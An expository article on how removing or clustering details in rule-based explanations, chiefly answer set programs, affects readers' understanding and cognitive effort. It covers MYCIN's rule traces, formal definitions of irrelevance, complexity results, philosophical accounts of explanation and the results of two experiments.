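# Abstraction in Symbolic Explanations: Cognitive Effort and Understanding

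## What is a symbolic explanation, and how are effort and understanding measured?

A symbolic explanation uses explicit rules and facts that a person can read to explain a conclusion. If a program advises against a drug, its explanation might consist of one rule (young children should not take the drug) and one fact (the patient is six). Programs that reason with written rules can supply such explanations easily, because they can print the rules they applied. The behaviour of neural networks depends instead on large arrays of numbers, so researchers have to build an explanation separately.

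An explanation that gives all the rules behind a conclusion may run to many lines, some of which may not affect the outcome. Abstraction means rewriting the explanation in a smaller vocabulary, either by deleting details (removal) or by replacing several details with one that covers them all (clustering). Testing whether this helps readers requires measuring both what they understand and their cognitive effort, the mental work of reading or applying an explanation.

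### Rule traces in expert systems

Explaining a conclusion by showing the rules behind it goes back to expert systems, programs from the 1970s and 1980s that stored specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. One of them, MYCIN, advised physicians on infections and antibiotics. A typical MYCIN rule, in English, is that if an organism's gram stain is negative and its shape is round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on the program's certainty scale) that the organism is *Neisseria*.

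MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that conclude an identity, then tried to establish their conditions, which could require further rules. Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations* how the program recorded these steps in a tree that the physician could query. When MYCIN asked whether an infection began in hospital, the physician could type WHY, and the program printed the rule that needed the answer, which was about the organism's category. A second WHY moved up one goal and printed the rule that used the category to find the identity. HOW moved down the tree and listed the rules that had established a condition, or replied "You said so" if the physician had typed in the information earlier, as with a gram stain.

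William Clancey then tried to teach medical students with the same rules, through a tutoring program named GUIDON, and found that the traces taught them little. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, Clancey blamed what the rules left out. One rule forbids tetracycline for patients under eight because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but neither bones nor teeth appear in the rule. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalled knowing every word of the tetracycline rule and still not seeing why it was correct. The order of MYCIN's questions was just as hard to understand, because it often reflected only the order in which the team had entered the rules.

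Adding the missing steps to an explanation has no natural stopping point. Clancey pointed out that a full account of the tetracycline rule soon reaches chemical bonding theory, and that the right level depends on the reader's purpose and prior knowledge. He proposed connecting a rule to a general pattern the reader already knows and dropping clauses that only give background. In a rule that begins "if the patient is over 17 and is an alcoholic", the age clause only excludes people for whom nobody would raise the question of alcoholism. A demonstration program removed such clauses from MYCIN's meningitis rules, leaving a single clause in the vast majority of them. Another rule gave five ranges of protein in the spinal fluid, each with its own certainty figures for several kinds of meningitis. An expert's much shorter version was to consider a virus below 40 and bacteria, fungi or tuberculosis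 above 100. These examples already involve both removal and clustering, done by hand. Clancey's evidence for them, though, came from a close reading of the rules and of how physicians talk, not from a test on readers.

### Answer set programming and its explanations

Recent experiments on abstraction use a different rule language, answer set programming (ASP). An ASP program consists of facts, which hold outright, and rules of the form *head ← body*, which mean that the head must hold whenever everything in the body holds. The body may contain "not". For example, "not musician" holds when "musician" can't be derived from the program. Adding a fact can therefore overturn an earlier conclusion, which never happens in ordinary deductive logic.

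The solutions of a problem are the program's answer sets, also known as stable models. Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur (2026), in *An XAI View on Explainable ASP*, a survey of explanation methods, illustrate the idea with an ageing donkey. Cut down to a single animal, with the facts "donkey" and "old", their two main rules are:

```
sold     ← donkey, old, not musician.
musician ← donkey, not sold.
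```

Each rule applies only if the other's conclusion is absent, so there is no obvious place to start. The definition of an answer set therefore tests candidate sets, such as {donkey, old, sold}. The first step deletes every rule with a "not" condition that the candidate contradicts. This removes the second rule, which requires "not sold". The next step erases the "not" conditions from the remaining rules, which leaves *sold ← donkey, old*. The facts and this rule yield exactly donkey, old and sold, so the candidate is an answer set. The set {donkey, old, musician} passes in the same way, so the program has two answer sets. A set containing both sold and musician fails because both rules are deleted and nothing supports either conclusion. In general, a set is an answer set if it is the smallest set that satisfies the facts and the rules left after these two steps.

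A program without "not" needs no such testing. Saribatur, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Observing the Effect of Abstraction on Understandability of Explanations*, use one about travelling to a conference called KI in Potsdam:

```
reachPotsdam ← takePlane.
reachPotsdam ← takeTrain.
attendKI     ← talkReady, register, reachPotsdam.
```

Suppose one traveller has a talk ready, has registered and takes the train. The facts are talkReady, register and takeTrain. The second rule applies and adds reachPotsdam. All three conditions of the last rule now hold, so it adds attendKI. No rule can add anything more, so the only answer set is {talkReady, register, takeTrain, reachPotsdam, attendKI}.

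That set contains the conclusion but no reasons for it. To get reasons, the experimenters used xclingo, a tool that records which rules fired and arranges them in a tree. Cabalar, Fandinno and Muñiz (2020), in *A System for Explainable Answer Set Programming*, introduced it. For this traveller it prints:

```
|__attendKI
|  |__talkReady
|  |__register
|  |__reachPotsdam
|  |  |__takeTrain
```

Each step down and to the right means "because", and lines at the same level under one parent are joint reasons for it. The traveller can attend because the talk is ready, the registration is done and Potsdam is within reach. Potsdam is within reach because of the train. The rule about planes did not fire, so it does not appear. A full trace like this, with nothing abstracted, is the default explanation.

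Even a default explanation involves some choices. In xclingo, programmers attach labels to rules, and the tool skips any step without one. Cabalar and colleagues give the example of a lamp that is off at time 20 because a switch was open at time 0. They don't label the rule that things stay as they are unless something changes them, so the explanation skips twenty identical steps. They also leave out every "not" condition, since the explanation would otherwise have to list every action that nobody took. This can leave out useful information. In the donkey example, xclingo's output gives only two reasons for selling the donkey, that it is a donkey and that it is old. The output of another tool, s(CASP), also includes the lack of evidence that it is a musician, which matters to anyone who wants to prevent the sale.

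### What accuracy captures

Most experiments on rule explanations define understanding by what a person can do after studying the explanation. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, took the idea from school reading tests, where pupils study a passage and answer questions about it. They define a program's comprehensibility for a given population as the mean accuracy with which people classify new material from the same domain after studying the program briefly, without seeing it again. The abstraction experiments measure understanding in much the same way, by having participants read explanations of a few cases and then judge new cases without help.

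Accuracy on new cases reveals gaps in what a reader has learned that a question about the original case would miss. For example, someone who has read only the tree above has no basis for deciding whether a traveller who flew can attend, because the tree doesn't mention planes.

Scores on test questions can misrepresent understanding. On yes-or-no questions, guessing gets about half of them right. If the material is easy, most people score near the maximum. In a pilot by Muggleton and colleagues, 13 of 16 computer science students answered every question correctly, so one version of a program could not score much better than another. Wording can also affect the answers. In 2025, Saribatur and colleagues asked participants whether flowers, mushrooms and cacti were "dangerous", and later suspected that some people chose "dangerous" out of caution.

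A deeper problem is that correct answers do not show what a person knows. A student could apply the tetracycline rule without error and not know about the drug's effect on teeth. People can also follow a rule without noticing it. *The Development of Cognitive Load Theory* (Sweller, 2023) describes puzzles from 1982 in which students had to turn one number into another using only "multiply by 3" and "subtract 69". Every puzzle could be solved by alternating the two operations. Most students kept solving the puzzles, but very few seemed aware of the pattern. To find out whether an explanation has made a rule explicit to someone, a researcher also has to ask them to state the rule.

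### What times and ratings capture

It takes effort to read an explanation once, and more effort to apply what one remembers of it to each new case. An explanation that is harder to read is not necessarily harder to apply. If a fuller explanation takes 30 seconds longer to read but makes each decision two seconds faster, it makes up the extra reading time after 15 decisions. An experiment that times only reading or only application cannot detect this tradeoff.

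Study time is the obvious measure of the reading stage. Muggleton and colleagues define "inspection time" as the time a person spends on a program before applying it. But their first experiment timed participants from when the problem appeared until they had answered all seven questions, and showed the rules again alongside the questions, so the recorded time includes both reading and answering. They had hoped to use time as a measure of lack of comprehension because it is easier to record. Slower participants did score lower, but the correlation of −0.38 was too weak for time to replace the scores, since it accounted for only about 14 percent of their variation.

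In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) measured cognitive effort by answer time on new cases and reported no reading times. Their results on effort therefore concern the later stage, when participants made decisions after the explanation was removed. The 2025 study reported no times at all. A quick answer may come from understanding the rule or from giving up, and a slow one from confusion or from care, so answer time has to be interpreted together with accuracy.

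Researchers can also ask people to rate their effort. A common measure, used for example in *Heart Rate and Heart Rate Variability Correlate with Clinical Reasoning Performance*, is a single question about the load a task imposed, answered on a scale from 1 to 9. Such ratings can capture effort that response time misses, since a person may work hard for ten seconds or idle for thirty. But they combine the load that the material imposes on a passive reader with the effort that a motivated reader chooses to invest, which Krieglstein, Beege and colleagues (2022) distinguish in *A Systematic Meta-analysis of the Reliability and Validity of Subjective Cognitive Load*. A high rating could therefore mean that the explanation was hard to follow or that the reader was interested in it. A rating collected at the end of a session, like the single item on memorisation in the 2025 study, also doesn't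 separate the effort of reading the explanation from the effort of applying it.

In both abstraction studies, participants rated their confidence after each decision by moving a slider from 0 to 100, or chose "I don't know". These ratings show how well people think they are doing, which matters if they must decide when to rely on themselves, but they do not measure accuracy. According to the meta-analysis *The Relation Between Perceived Mental Effort, Monitoring Judgments, and Learning Outcomes* (2024), learners who feel that they are working harder judge their learning to be worse, but felt effort is only indirectly linked to actual learning. An explanation could therefore raise confidence simply by making a task feel easy.

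### Working memory and cognitive load

The usual explanation for why extra detail takes effort starts with working memory, the small store in which people hold and combine information they are currently using. The psychologist George Miller put its capacity at about seven items. Nelson Cowan later proposed about four chunks, a chunk being a group of items that a person already knows as a unit. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example 911 007 101 123, which has twelve digits but only four chunks for someone who recognises each group. Chunking does not remove the load of extra items entirely, however. In experiments discussed in *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory*, recall tended to fall as lists grew longer even when the number of chunks stayed the same.

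The number of lines in an explanation is a poor guide to its difficulty. A physician reads "compromised host", a phrase in several of Clancey's examples, as one chunk meaning a patient with weakened defences, but a newcomer reads two words that need explaining.

Cognitive load theory, which Sweller began to develop in the 1980s, applies these limits to teaching. Intrinsic load comes from the material's own complexity and depends on how many elements a learner must consider at once. Foreign vocabulary has little intrinsic load because each word can be learned separately, while an algebraic equation has more because a change in one part affects the rest. Extraneous load comes from how the material is presented and what learners have to do with it. Germane load originally meant a third, productive kind of load, the work of learning itself. Sweller no longer counts it as an independent source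 because he argues that the other two explain all the available data.

In the conference program, the need to check three conditions together is intrinsic load, and a badly laid out tree would add extraneous load. Because the loads add up, the theory predicts that clutter will do the most harm when the material is already hard. A reader with capacity to spare may hardly notice it.

Such claims would be easier to test if the types of load could be measured separately, which researchers try to do with questionnaires. In *Better together?*, a 2026 study, participants rated statements such as "The content of this activity was very complex" for intrinsic load, and others about unclear instructions for extraneous load. Krieglstein and colleagues found that the four most common questionnaires were reasonably consistent internally, and their results gave some support to a division into three types.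 But the correlations between the types partly contradicted the theory, and they doubt that learners can tell the types apart. For example, a learner who finds biochemistry difficult may attribute the difficulty to the textbook. In *Development and Validation of Two Instruments*, Klepsch, Schmitz and Seufert (2017) trained learners in the distinctions before asking for ratings. Germane load has been the hardest to measure. *Measuring cognitive load*, a study of medical students, describes earlier work in which the germane items clustered neatly but were unrelated to performance.

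Saribatur and colleagues begin their 2026 paper by stating that raw logical traces often impose a high extraneous load. However, their experiments on abstraction measured accuracy, time and confidence, which don't distinguish one kind of load from another. Deleting a condition from an explanation makes the presentation clearer and also leaves the reader with one fewer condition to remember and check, so faster answers could come from either change.

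## When is a detail irrelevant?

Clancey studied MYCIN's rules himself to decide which clauses a reader could do without. Researchers in answer set programming have since defined irrelevance in ways that a computer can check. Under all their definitions, a detail is irrelevant if a program without it gives answers that match the original's. The definitions differ in how closely the answers must match and in how many situations they must do so, so a detail can be irrelevant under one definition but not another.

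### Removal and clustering as a mapping

Saribatur and colleagues illustrate their 2026 definition with a made-up program about flowers:

```
needsWater ← habitatWater.
needsWater ← habitatMud.
scent      ← spiky, needsWater, headLargerLeaf.
```

A flower that lives in water or mud needs water. A flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water, and has a head larger than its leaves. Each basic statement, such as "spiky", is an atom, and a set of atoms stated as facts describes a flower.

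An abstraction starts with a mapping, written m, from the program's atoms to a smaller set of atoms. To cluster several atoms, m sends them all to one new atom. To remove an atom, m sends it to ⊤, the symbol for "true". A condition that is always true makes no difference to a rule, so it can go. Atoms that need no change go to themselves. In the flower example, m removes one atom and clusters two:

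```
m(spiky) = ⊤
m(habitatWater) = m(habitatMud) = habitatWaterOrMud
```

Applying m to every atom in the original program, P, gives the abstracted program m(P):

```
needsWater ← habitatWaterOrMud.
scent      ← needsWater, headLargerLeaf.
```

The two rules about water are now identical, so one is enough. The same mapping shortens facts and answer sets. For example, the facts "spiky, habitatMud" become "habitatWaterOrMud".

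### Omission that keeps every answer set

*Omission-based Abstraction for Answer Set Programs* (Saribatur and Eiter, 2020) gives the most lenient definition. A program Q is an abstraction of P if the mapping m takes every answer set of P to an answer set of Q, or m(AS(P)) ⊆ AS(Q), where AS(P) is the set of P's answer sets. Q may also have answer sets that correspond to no answer set of P, which the paper calls spurious.

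Their method only removes atoms. A rule that mentions none of the omitted atoms stays as it is. If an omitted atom occurs in a rule's body, the method deletes the atom and makes the head optional. Omitting "spiky" turns the last flower rule into this one:

```
{scent} ← needsWater, headLargerLeaf.
```

The braces mean that scent may or may not hold when the conditions hold. Abstraction removes rules whose head is an omitted atom. It also removes constraints (rules that forbid a combination of atoms) that mention an omitted atom, because a shortened constraint would forbid more than the original and could eliminate genuine answers.

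A large-headed flower in water now gets two answer sets, one with a scent and one without. The scentless one is spurious if the flower's leaves are spiky, and the scented one is spurious if they aren't. The true answer is always one of the two, but the abstracted program no longer determines which.

Getting rid of spurious answers can mean undoing the whole omission. Saribatur and Eiter give this example:

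```
c ← not d.
d ← not c.
a ← not b, c.
b ← d.
```

Its answer sets are {a, c} and {b, d}. Omitting b and d makes c optional, and a optional when c is present, so the answer sets become {a, c}, {c} and the empty set. The empty set is what remains of {b, d}, but {c} is spurious because c never occurs without a in the original program. Restoring only b or only d doesn't eliminate {c}. Omitting a and c instead gives {b, d} and the empty set, which are exactly the original answer sets with a and c removed. An omission that produces no spurious answer sets is called faithful.

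Omission can also explain why a problem has no solution. If the shortened program has no answer sets, then neither does the original, because omission would have preserved any it had. For example, two colours are not enough to colour the points of a network so that linked points always differ if three of the points are all linked to one another. Omitting all the points except those three leaves a program that still has no answer set, and the remaining triangle explains why. However, omission is of little use for explaining why a particular flower has a scent if the shortened program leaves open whether it has one.

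### Abstraction that is safe for every set of facts

A much stricter definition requires the answers to match exactly, whatever facts anyone adds to the program. Saribatur, Knorr and colleagues, in *On Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Answer Set Programming*, call Q a uniform m-abstraction of P if the following equation holds for every set of facts F:

m(AS(P ∪ F)) = AS(Q ∪ m(F))

The left side adds the facts to the original program, solves it, and then abstracts the answers. The right side abstracts the facts first and then solves the abstracted program. Both sides must give the same answers.

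F can be any set of the program's atoms. It may describe an impossible flower that lives in both sand and water, or include an intermediate conclusion, such as needsWater, as a fact. The flower example has eight atoms (the six in the rules, plus habitatSand and headSmallerLeaf), so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of facts.

Clustering water with mud, and changing nothing else, is safe for all 256 sets of facts. The program has no "not", so each set of facts leads to exactly one answer set. In the original program, needsWater holds if the facts include habitatWater, habitatMud or needsWater itself. In the clustered program, it holds if the mapped facts include habitatWaterOrMud or needsWater. The mapped facts include habitatWaterOrMud exactly when the original facts include at least one of the two habitats, so needsWater always comes out the same. So does scent, which depends on needsWater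 and two atoms that the clustering doesn't change.

Saribatur and Woltran, in *Foundations for Projecting Away the Irrelevant in ASP Programs*, apply the same equation to removal and derive a simple test from it. If two sets of facts look the same once an atom is removed, their answers must look the same too. Removing "spiky" fails this test. Two flowers in water with large heads, one with spiky leaves and one without, have identical descriptions after the removal, but the spiky one has a scent and the other does not. No program that sees only the shortened description can be right about both.

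Some removals do pass. In this program of theirs, the first rule means that at least one of x and y holds:

```
x ∨ y.
a ← x, c.
a ← y, c.
```

Whichever of the two it is, a follows if c holds. Both x and y can go, which leaves only *a ← c*.

Saribatur and Woltran also define a strong version of the test, which allows new rules as well as new facts, with some limits on their form. An atom passes only if it behaves like a fact of the program. If the flower program contained the line "spiky.", which would give every flower spiky leaves, the atom would pass even this test. An explanation that leaves out the spiky leaves is therefore correct for a program with that extra assumption, which the reader never sees.

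### A program with no useful abstraction

Some programs allow no uniform abstraction at all, apart from the trivial mapping that changes nothing. Saribatur and colleagues give a program with a single rule:

```
a ← not a, b.
```

If a means "has a licence" and b means "drives", the rule works as a ban on driving without a licence. When someone drives and nothing else establishes that they have a licence, the program has no answer set. An answer set can't leave a out, because the rule would then apply and add it. It can't include a either, because the rule would no longer apply and nothing would support a.

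The rule has no irrelevant detail because its purpose is to distinguish its two atoms. The only possible cluster joins a and b into one atom, k. The fact a alone gives the answer set {a}, which becomes {k}, while the fact b alone gives no answer set. Both facts map to k, so the abstracted program would need both to have an answer set and to have none for the same input. Removal fails for a similar reason. Without b, a law-abiding person who doesn't drive looks the same as an unlicensed driver, and without a, licensed and unlicensed drivers look the same.

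Even where an abstraction exists, replacing atoms in the text of the rules may not produce it. Consider two rules that make a and b alternatives:

```
a ← not b.
b ← not a.
```

Either a or b always holds, so if k stands for "a or b", the correct abstraction is the fact k. But replacing a and b with k gives *k ← not k*, which has no answer set. Saribatur and colleagues proved that plain replacement works whenever an abstraction exists and no clustered atom comes after a "not". The flower program has no "not", so it meets that condition.

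### Admitting only some facts

The requirement to cover every set of facts rules out some sensible abstractions because of inputs that nobody would ever supply. Knorr, Saribatur and Gonçalves, in *Beyond Uniform*, a 2026 paper, give the example of a student who takes either a course on knowledge representation (a) or a software seminar (b). The knowledge representation course counts as an AI course (c):

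```
a ← not b.
b ← not a.
c ← a.
```

Suppose a planner clusters a and c as "core course" (k). Adding the fact a gives one answer set, {a, c}, which becomes {k}. Adding c gives two, {a, c} and {b, c}, which become {k} and {b, k}. Both facts become k, so an abstract program would have to give different results for the same input, and no uniform abstraction exists. But students enter only the courses they take, and c is a label the program derives, so c would never be added as a fact.

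Knorr and colleagues therefore require the equation only for facts from a chosen set B. This solves the problem when B = {a, b}, because the program *k ← not b, b ← not k* gives matching answers for all four possible inputs: no facts, a alone, b alone, and both. If B contains none of the atoms in any cluster, an abstraction always exists, though it may need rules with a double "not" that ordinary programs lack.

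Restricting the facts does not make it safe to remove "spiky". If B contains spiky, the two flowers that differ only in their leaves are still a counterexample. If B leaves it out, no input can contain spiky leaves, so spiky is always false, because an atom that neither the facts nor the rules establish is false. The scent rule can then never apply, so an abstraction exists, but it has no scent rule. B limits which facts may appear but cannot require that a particular fact always does.

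For removal, *A Unified View on Forgetting and Strong Equivalence Notions in Answer Set Programming* (Saribatur and Woltran, 2023) uses a similar set B to connect several of these definitions. B limits which atoms added rules may contain. If B is empty, nothing can be added, and the requirement reduces to a faithful omission. If B contains every atom, the requirement becomes the strong test that only fact-like atoms pass.

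### Abstraction that is safe for listed cases

The human experiments use a definition called χ-irrelevance, which requires the equation to hold only for an explicit list of cases, χ. Saribatur and colleagues list three flowers in χ, all with spiky leaves. The table applies the equation to these three flowers and to a fourth that is not in χ.

| Facts | Answer set of the original program, after mapping | Answer set of the abstracted program |
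|---|---|---|
| spiky, habitatWater, headLargerLeaf | habitatWaterOrMud, headLargerLeaf, needsWater, scent | the same |
| spiky, habitatMud, headSmallerLeaf | habitatWaterOrMud, headSmallerLeaf, needsWater | the same |
| spiky, habitatSand, headLargerLeaf | habitatSand, headLargerLeaf | the same |
| habitatWater, headLargerLeaf (not in χ) | habitatWaterOrMud, headLargerLeaf, needsWater | habitatWaterOrMud, headLargerLeaf, needsWater, **scent** |

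The first flower meets all three conditions for a scent. The second needs water, but its head is too small. The third has a large head but lives in sand, so it doesn't need water. The abstracted program gets all three right. The fourth has no spiky leaves, so it has no scent under the original rules, but the abstracted program predicts one. This error comes entirely from dropping the condition about spiky leaves, not from clustering water and mud.

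The removal works for any χ that excludes flowers without spikes that have large heads and live in water or mud. Two kinds of leaves, three habitats and two head sizes make twelve possible flowers, and the abstracted program is right about all but these two. A flower without spikes that lives in sand can be added to χ, for example, because neither program gives it a scent. A detail can therefore be χ-irrelevant even if the cases in χ don't all share it, as long as it doesn't change the answer in any of them.

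Two versions of a block-stacking problem show how this differs from the uniform test. In the first, from Saribatur and Woltran, the blocks have colours that play no role in planning the moves, so the colours can be safely removed for any starting position. In the second, from the 2026 paper, a robot can move only coloured blocks, and every block in the listed starting positions has a colour. The condition that a block must be coloured appears in the full explanation of each move but never separates one case from another, so it is χ-irrelevant. It becomes relevant if a starting position with an uncoloured block is added.

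If χ contained every possible set of facts, the equation would apply to the same sets of facts as uniform abstraction. χ-irrelevance would still be stricter in one respect, because it requires that simply replacing the atoms gives the right answers, while uniform abstraction allows any program Q that does so. Clustering the two alternatives a and b fails this requirement, even though a correct uniform abstraction exists.

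### How hard is it to check?

Computer scientists classify problems like these by how many times "for every" and "there is" alternate in the question. In an NP problem, the question is whether there is a candidate that passes a quick check, and in a coNP problem, it is whether every candidate does. Questions in the classes Π₂ᵖ, Π₃ᵖ and Π₄ᵖ begin with "for every" and have two, three and four alternating layers, respectively. A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as hard as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

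| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Does an omission leave no spurious answers? (rules with a single atom as head) | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can these atoms be removed safely for every set of facts? | Π₃ᵖ-complete |
| Can these atoms be clustered safely for every set of facts? | Π₃ᵖ-complete |
| Can these atoms be clustered safely for facts from B? | in Π₄ᵖ, Π₃ᵖ-hard |
| Is Q a correct uniform abstraction of P? | in Π₃ᵖ, Π₂ᵖ-hard |

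The three layers of Π₃ᵖ come from the test for safe removal and clustering. For every two sets of facts that look alike after mapping, and every answer set of one, the other must have a matching answer set. To confirm that a set is an answer set, a computer has to check that every smaller set fails, which is slow when a rule's head can contain several alternative atoms.

Building the shortened program is easier than checking its answers. For omission, Saribatur and Eiter need only one pass through the rules, but deciding whether even a single abstract answer is spurious is coNP-complete. The choice of B can also greatly change the difficulty. Knorr and colleagues point out that when B contains none of the clustered atoms, the abstraction always exists, so no check is needed.

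These are worst cases for large, complicated programs. In programs without "not" or alternative heads, a computer finds the only answer set by applying rules until nothing new appears. Checking the three flowers takes six short runs, two per flower, one for each side of the equation. For programs of this kind in general, the complexity of testing whether a given Q is a correct uniform abstraction drops to coNP.

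Someone still has to propose a mapping to check. Eight atoms can be removed or clustered in 21,147 ways, and twenty atoms in more than 400 trillion. Saribatur and colleagues think finding the right abstraction automatically is probably infeasible without some guidance.

### Difference-making and removal

Philosophers of science face a similar problem with causes, because the complete causal history of an event contains far more than anyone needs to explain it. In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens proposed the kairetic account, a procedure for finding the factors that made a difference. According to the review of *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the procedure starts with true statements that entail the event through a derivation that mirrors how the event came about. The next step is to find the more abstract version of these statements that best combines generality, cohesion and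 accuracy. The factors in that version are the ones that made a difference. An article on the book in The Montreal Review gives collisions between gas molecules as an example of an irrelevant factor. A model of a gas can ignore them because they make no difference to whether the gas obeys Boyle's law, which relates pressure to volume.

This resembles removal, since both discard whatever isn't needed to reach the conclusion, but they differ on the spiky leaves. If we treat the original rules as if they described causes and drop "spiky" from the first flower's three facts, the scent no longer follows, so spiky leaves are a difference-maker. Under χ-irrelevance, the condition disappears from the rule as well as from the facts. The scent still follows, but from a rule that is false of flowers in general, and Strevens requires true statements. A closer match to his test is the program in which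 a follows from c together with either x or y, because it makes no difference to a which of x and y holds.

The disagreement arises because Strevens wants to explain why an event happened, while removal within χ picks out what separates the scented flowers on a list from the rest. Spiky leaves can't do that if every flower has them. Saribatur and colleagues raise a related doubt about their own definition, that removal may capture specificity and not abstraction. They compare it to deciding whether a cat is Siamese, where eye colour helps but whiskers don't, because all cats have them. Choosing details this way is sensible for someone who already knows that the animal is a cat, but it would be a poor way to explain what a Siamese cat is to someone who had never seen a cat.

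Discarding statements also causes trouble when either of two causes would have been enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* discuss Billy and Suzy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Billy's rock shatters it, but Suzy's would have if Billy's hadn't. If the shattering follows from Suzy's throw alone, Billy's throw seems dispensable, even though it caused the shattering. Strevens's requirement that the derivation mirror the causal process is supposed to exclude such cases, but Hall, in *Comments on Michael Strevens's Depth*, finds problems with that requirement.

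Logic programs have a simpler version of the same difficulty. If the facts place a flower in both water and mud, either fact can be removed and the program will still conclude that the flower needs water, but not both. A procedure that deletes one fact at a time removes one of them arbitrarily. Clustering avoids this by merging the two facts into one.

### Proportionality and clustering

Clustering has its own counterpart in philosophy, proportionality, which Stephen Yablo introduced in 1992. For example, a pigeon named Sophie pecks at red targets and nothing else. If she pecks at a scarlet target, "scarlet" is too specific to explain why, because she would have pecked at crimson as well. "Coloured" is too general, because she would have ignored green. "Red" is proportional to the effect because it covers exactly the shades that make her peck.

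With only two shades of red, Sophie's behaviour takes two rules:

```
peck ← scarlet.
peck ← crimson.
```

Clustering scarlet and crimson as "red" gives *peck ← red*, which is safe for every set of facts. Adding cyan to the cluster would fail because it would make scarlet and cyan the same fact, although scarlet makes Sophie peck and cyan doesn't. The equation therefore rules out explanations that are too general, but it still allows ones that are too specific, since a mapping that keeps every shade separate also satisfies it. One could capture all of proportionality by choosing the coarsest mapping that satisfies the equation, but there is a well-known objection to this.

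### Is "water or mud" an artificial category?

"Red" is an ordinary category, while "water or mud" looks like two habitats joined by "or". If a definition lets anyone join details this way, it can apparently produce categories that explain nothing.

In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2014) objects to James Woodward's interventionist theory of explanation, which some philosophers have used to defend proportionality. On Woodward's theory, an explanation identifies variables that someone could change in order to change the outcome. Franklin-Hall argues that the theory puts too few limits on what counts as a variable, which leads to one of two bad results.

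The first is that the theory gives no reason to prefer "red" to "scarlet". Take a variable with just two values, scarlet and cyan. Changing it from one to the other changes whether Sophie pecks, so it seems to explain the pecking just as well as "red or not" does. One can avoid this by requiring the values of a variable to cover every possibility. "Scarlet or not" then explains the pecking less well than "red or not", because Sophie still pecks when the color changes from scarlet to crimson.

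But the theory now leads to explanations that are too abstract. Suppose Sophie also pecks whenever someone tickles her chin. "Shown red or tickled" then covers more of the circumstances in which she pecks than "shown red" does. Adding every other possible trigger reduces the explanation to little more than "something happened that makes pigeons peck". Franklin-Hall calls explanations at this level virtually vacuous.

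The ASP equation has the same weakness. If we add the rule *peck ← tickled* to the pigeon program, clustering "red" with "tickled" is safe for every set of facts. Clustering "red", "tickled" and "peck" into one atom, k, is also safe, but every rule then becomes *k ← k*, so the explanation of why Sophie pecks is circular. In the flower program, the equation allows the cluster "lives in sand or has a small head", because neither atom appears in any rule. Saribatur and colleagues acknowledge the problem. In their travel example, the definition allows "takes the train" to be clustered with "reaches Hanoi", which combines a means of transport with its result. They plan to let only certain types of atoms form clusters.

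One of several replies philosophers have made to Franklin-Hall appeals to the purpose of explanation. If people want explanations so that they know what they could have changed, an explanation has to be specific enough to point to something they can do. Sophie's trainer can work out which targets to put away from "red", but not from "some trigger or other". "Water or mud" does well by this standard because it names both habitats and makes clear that moving the flower to sand would remove its need for water.

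Another reply is that the members of a category must be similar to one another. Shades of red are next to each other in the range of colours, whereas a red target and a tickle have nothing in common except their effect on Sophie. Water and mud also meet this requirement, since both are wet, but "sand or a small head" does not. Strevens's requirement of cohesion plays a similar role in his theory.

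In a comment on Hitchcock's *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Woodward describes proportionality in terms of how fully a causal claim represents the dependencies relevant to an effect. A single variable for "red or tickled" represents them less fully than two separate variables, which cover the same cases and also show that the trainer can change one without the other.

The replies suggest two ways a programmer could restrict clusters. The first is to cluster only values of the same attribute, such as water, mud and sand for a flower's habitat, or scarlet and crimson for a target's colour. The second is never to cluster the conclusion with anything. Together, these restrictions exclude "red or tickled", "sand or a small head" and the explanation that a pigeon pecks because it pecks, but still allow "water or mud".

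The objection therefore succeeds against the equation alone but not against this cluster. The restrictions won't settle every case. If a rule treated flowers in water and flowers in dry sand alike, "water or sand" would combine two values of one attribute and give correct answers, but the reader would wonder what the two have in common. Gebharter (2023), in *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher level causation and explanation*, observes that proportionality is intuitive but has proved difficult to define clearly and consistently. A computer can verify that a cluster never changes an answer, but judging whether its members belong together requires knowledge about habitats or colours that the rules don't contain, so someone has to supply it.

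## Do people reason better when irrelevant details are removed or grouped?

Only two published experiments test this question directly, and their results differ. In 2025, Saribatur and colleagues found no sign that removal or clustering changed how accurately students judged new cases. In 2026, Saribatur and colleagues ran a similar experiment with new labels and different participants. People who read clustered explanations made fewer errors, and people whose explanations combined clustering with removal also answered faster. The researchers concluded that clustering improves understanding and that removal reduces cognitive effort, but their statistics support only part of that conclusion.

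### The experiment with students

The 2025 experiment was an online survey of 71 psychology and computer science students at two universities, who took part for course credit. They learned three rules, one each about flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each rule, they first saw two specimens that counted as "dangerous", each with a picture, a table of its attributes and an explanation of why it was dangerous. They then judged six new specimens, three of them dangerous, without any explanations.

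Each student read one of four kinds of explanation, chosen at random: the default, one with clustering, one with removal, or one with both. This 2×2 design combines two yes-or-no choices, so every student's results help test both clustering and removal. To test clustering, for instance, researchers can compare everyone whose explanation used clustering with everyone whose explanation didn't, whether or not it also used removal.

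Saribatur and colleagues used an analysis of variance, which compares the variation between groups with the variation among people in the same group. The resulting ratio, F, is around 1 if the explanations make no difference. The p-value is the probability of an F at least as large as the one observed if there is no difference, and researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

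| 2025 experiment | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | F = 1.30, p = 0.26 | F = 0.29, p = 0.59 |
| Removal | F = 0.74, p = 0.39 | F = 0.08, p = 0.78 |
| Interaction (does the effect of one depend on the other?) | F = 0.24, p = 0.63 | F = 0.20, p = 0.66 |
| All four groups compared at once | F = 0.74, p = 0.53 | F = 0.19, p = 0.91 |

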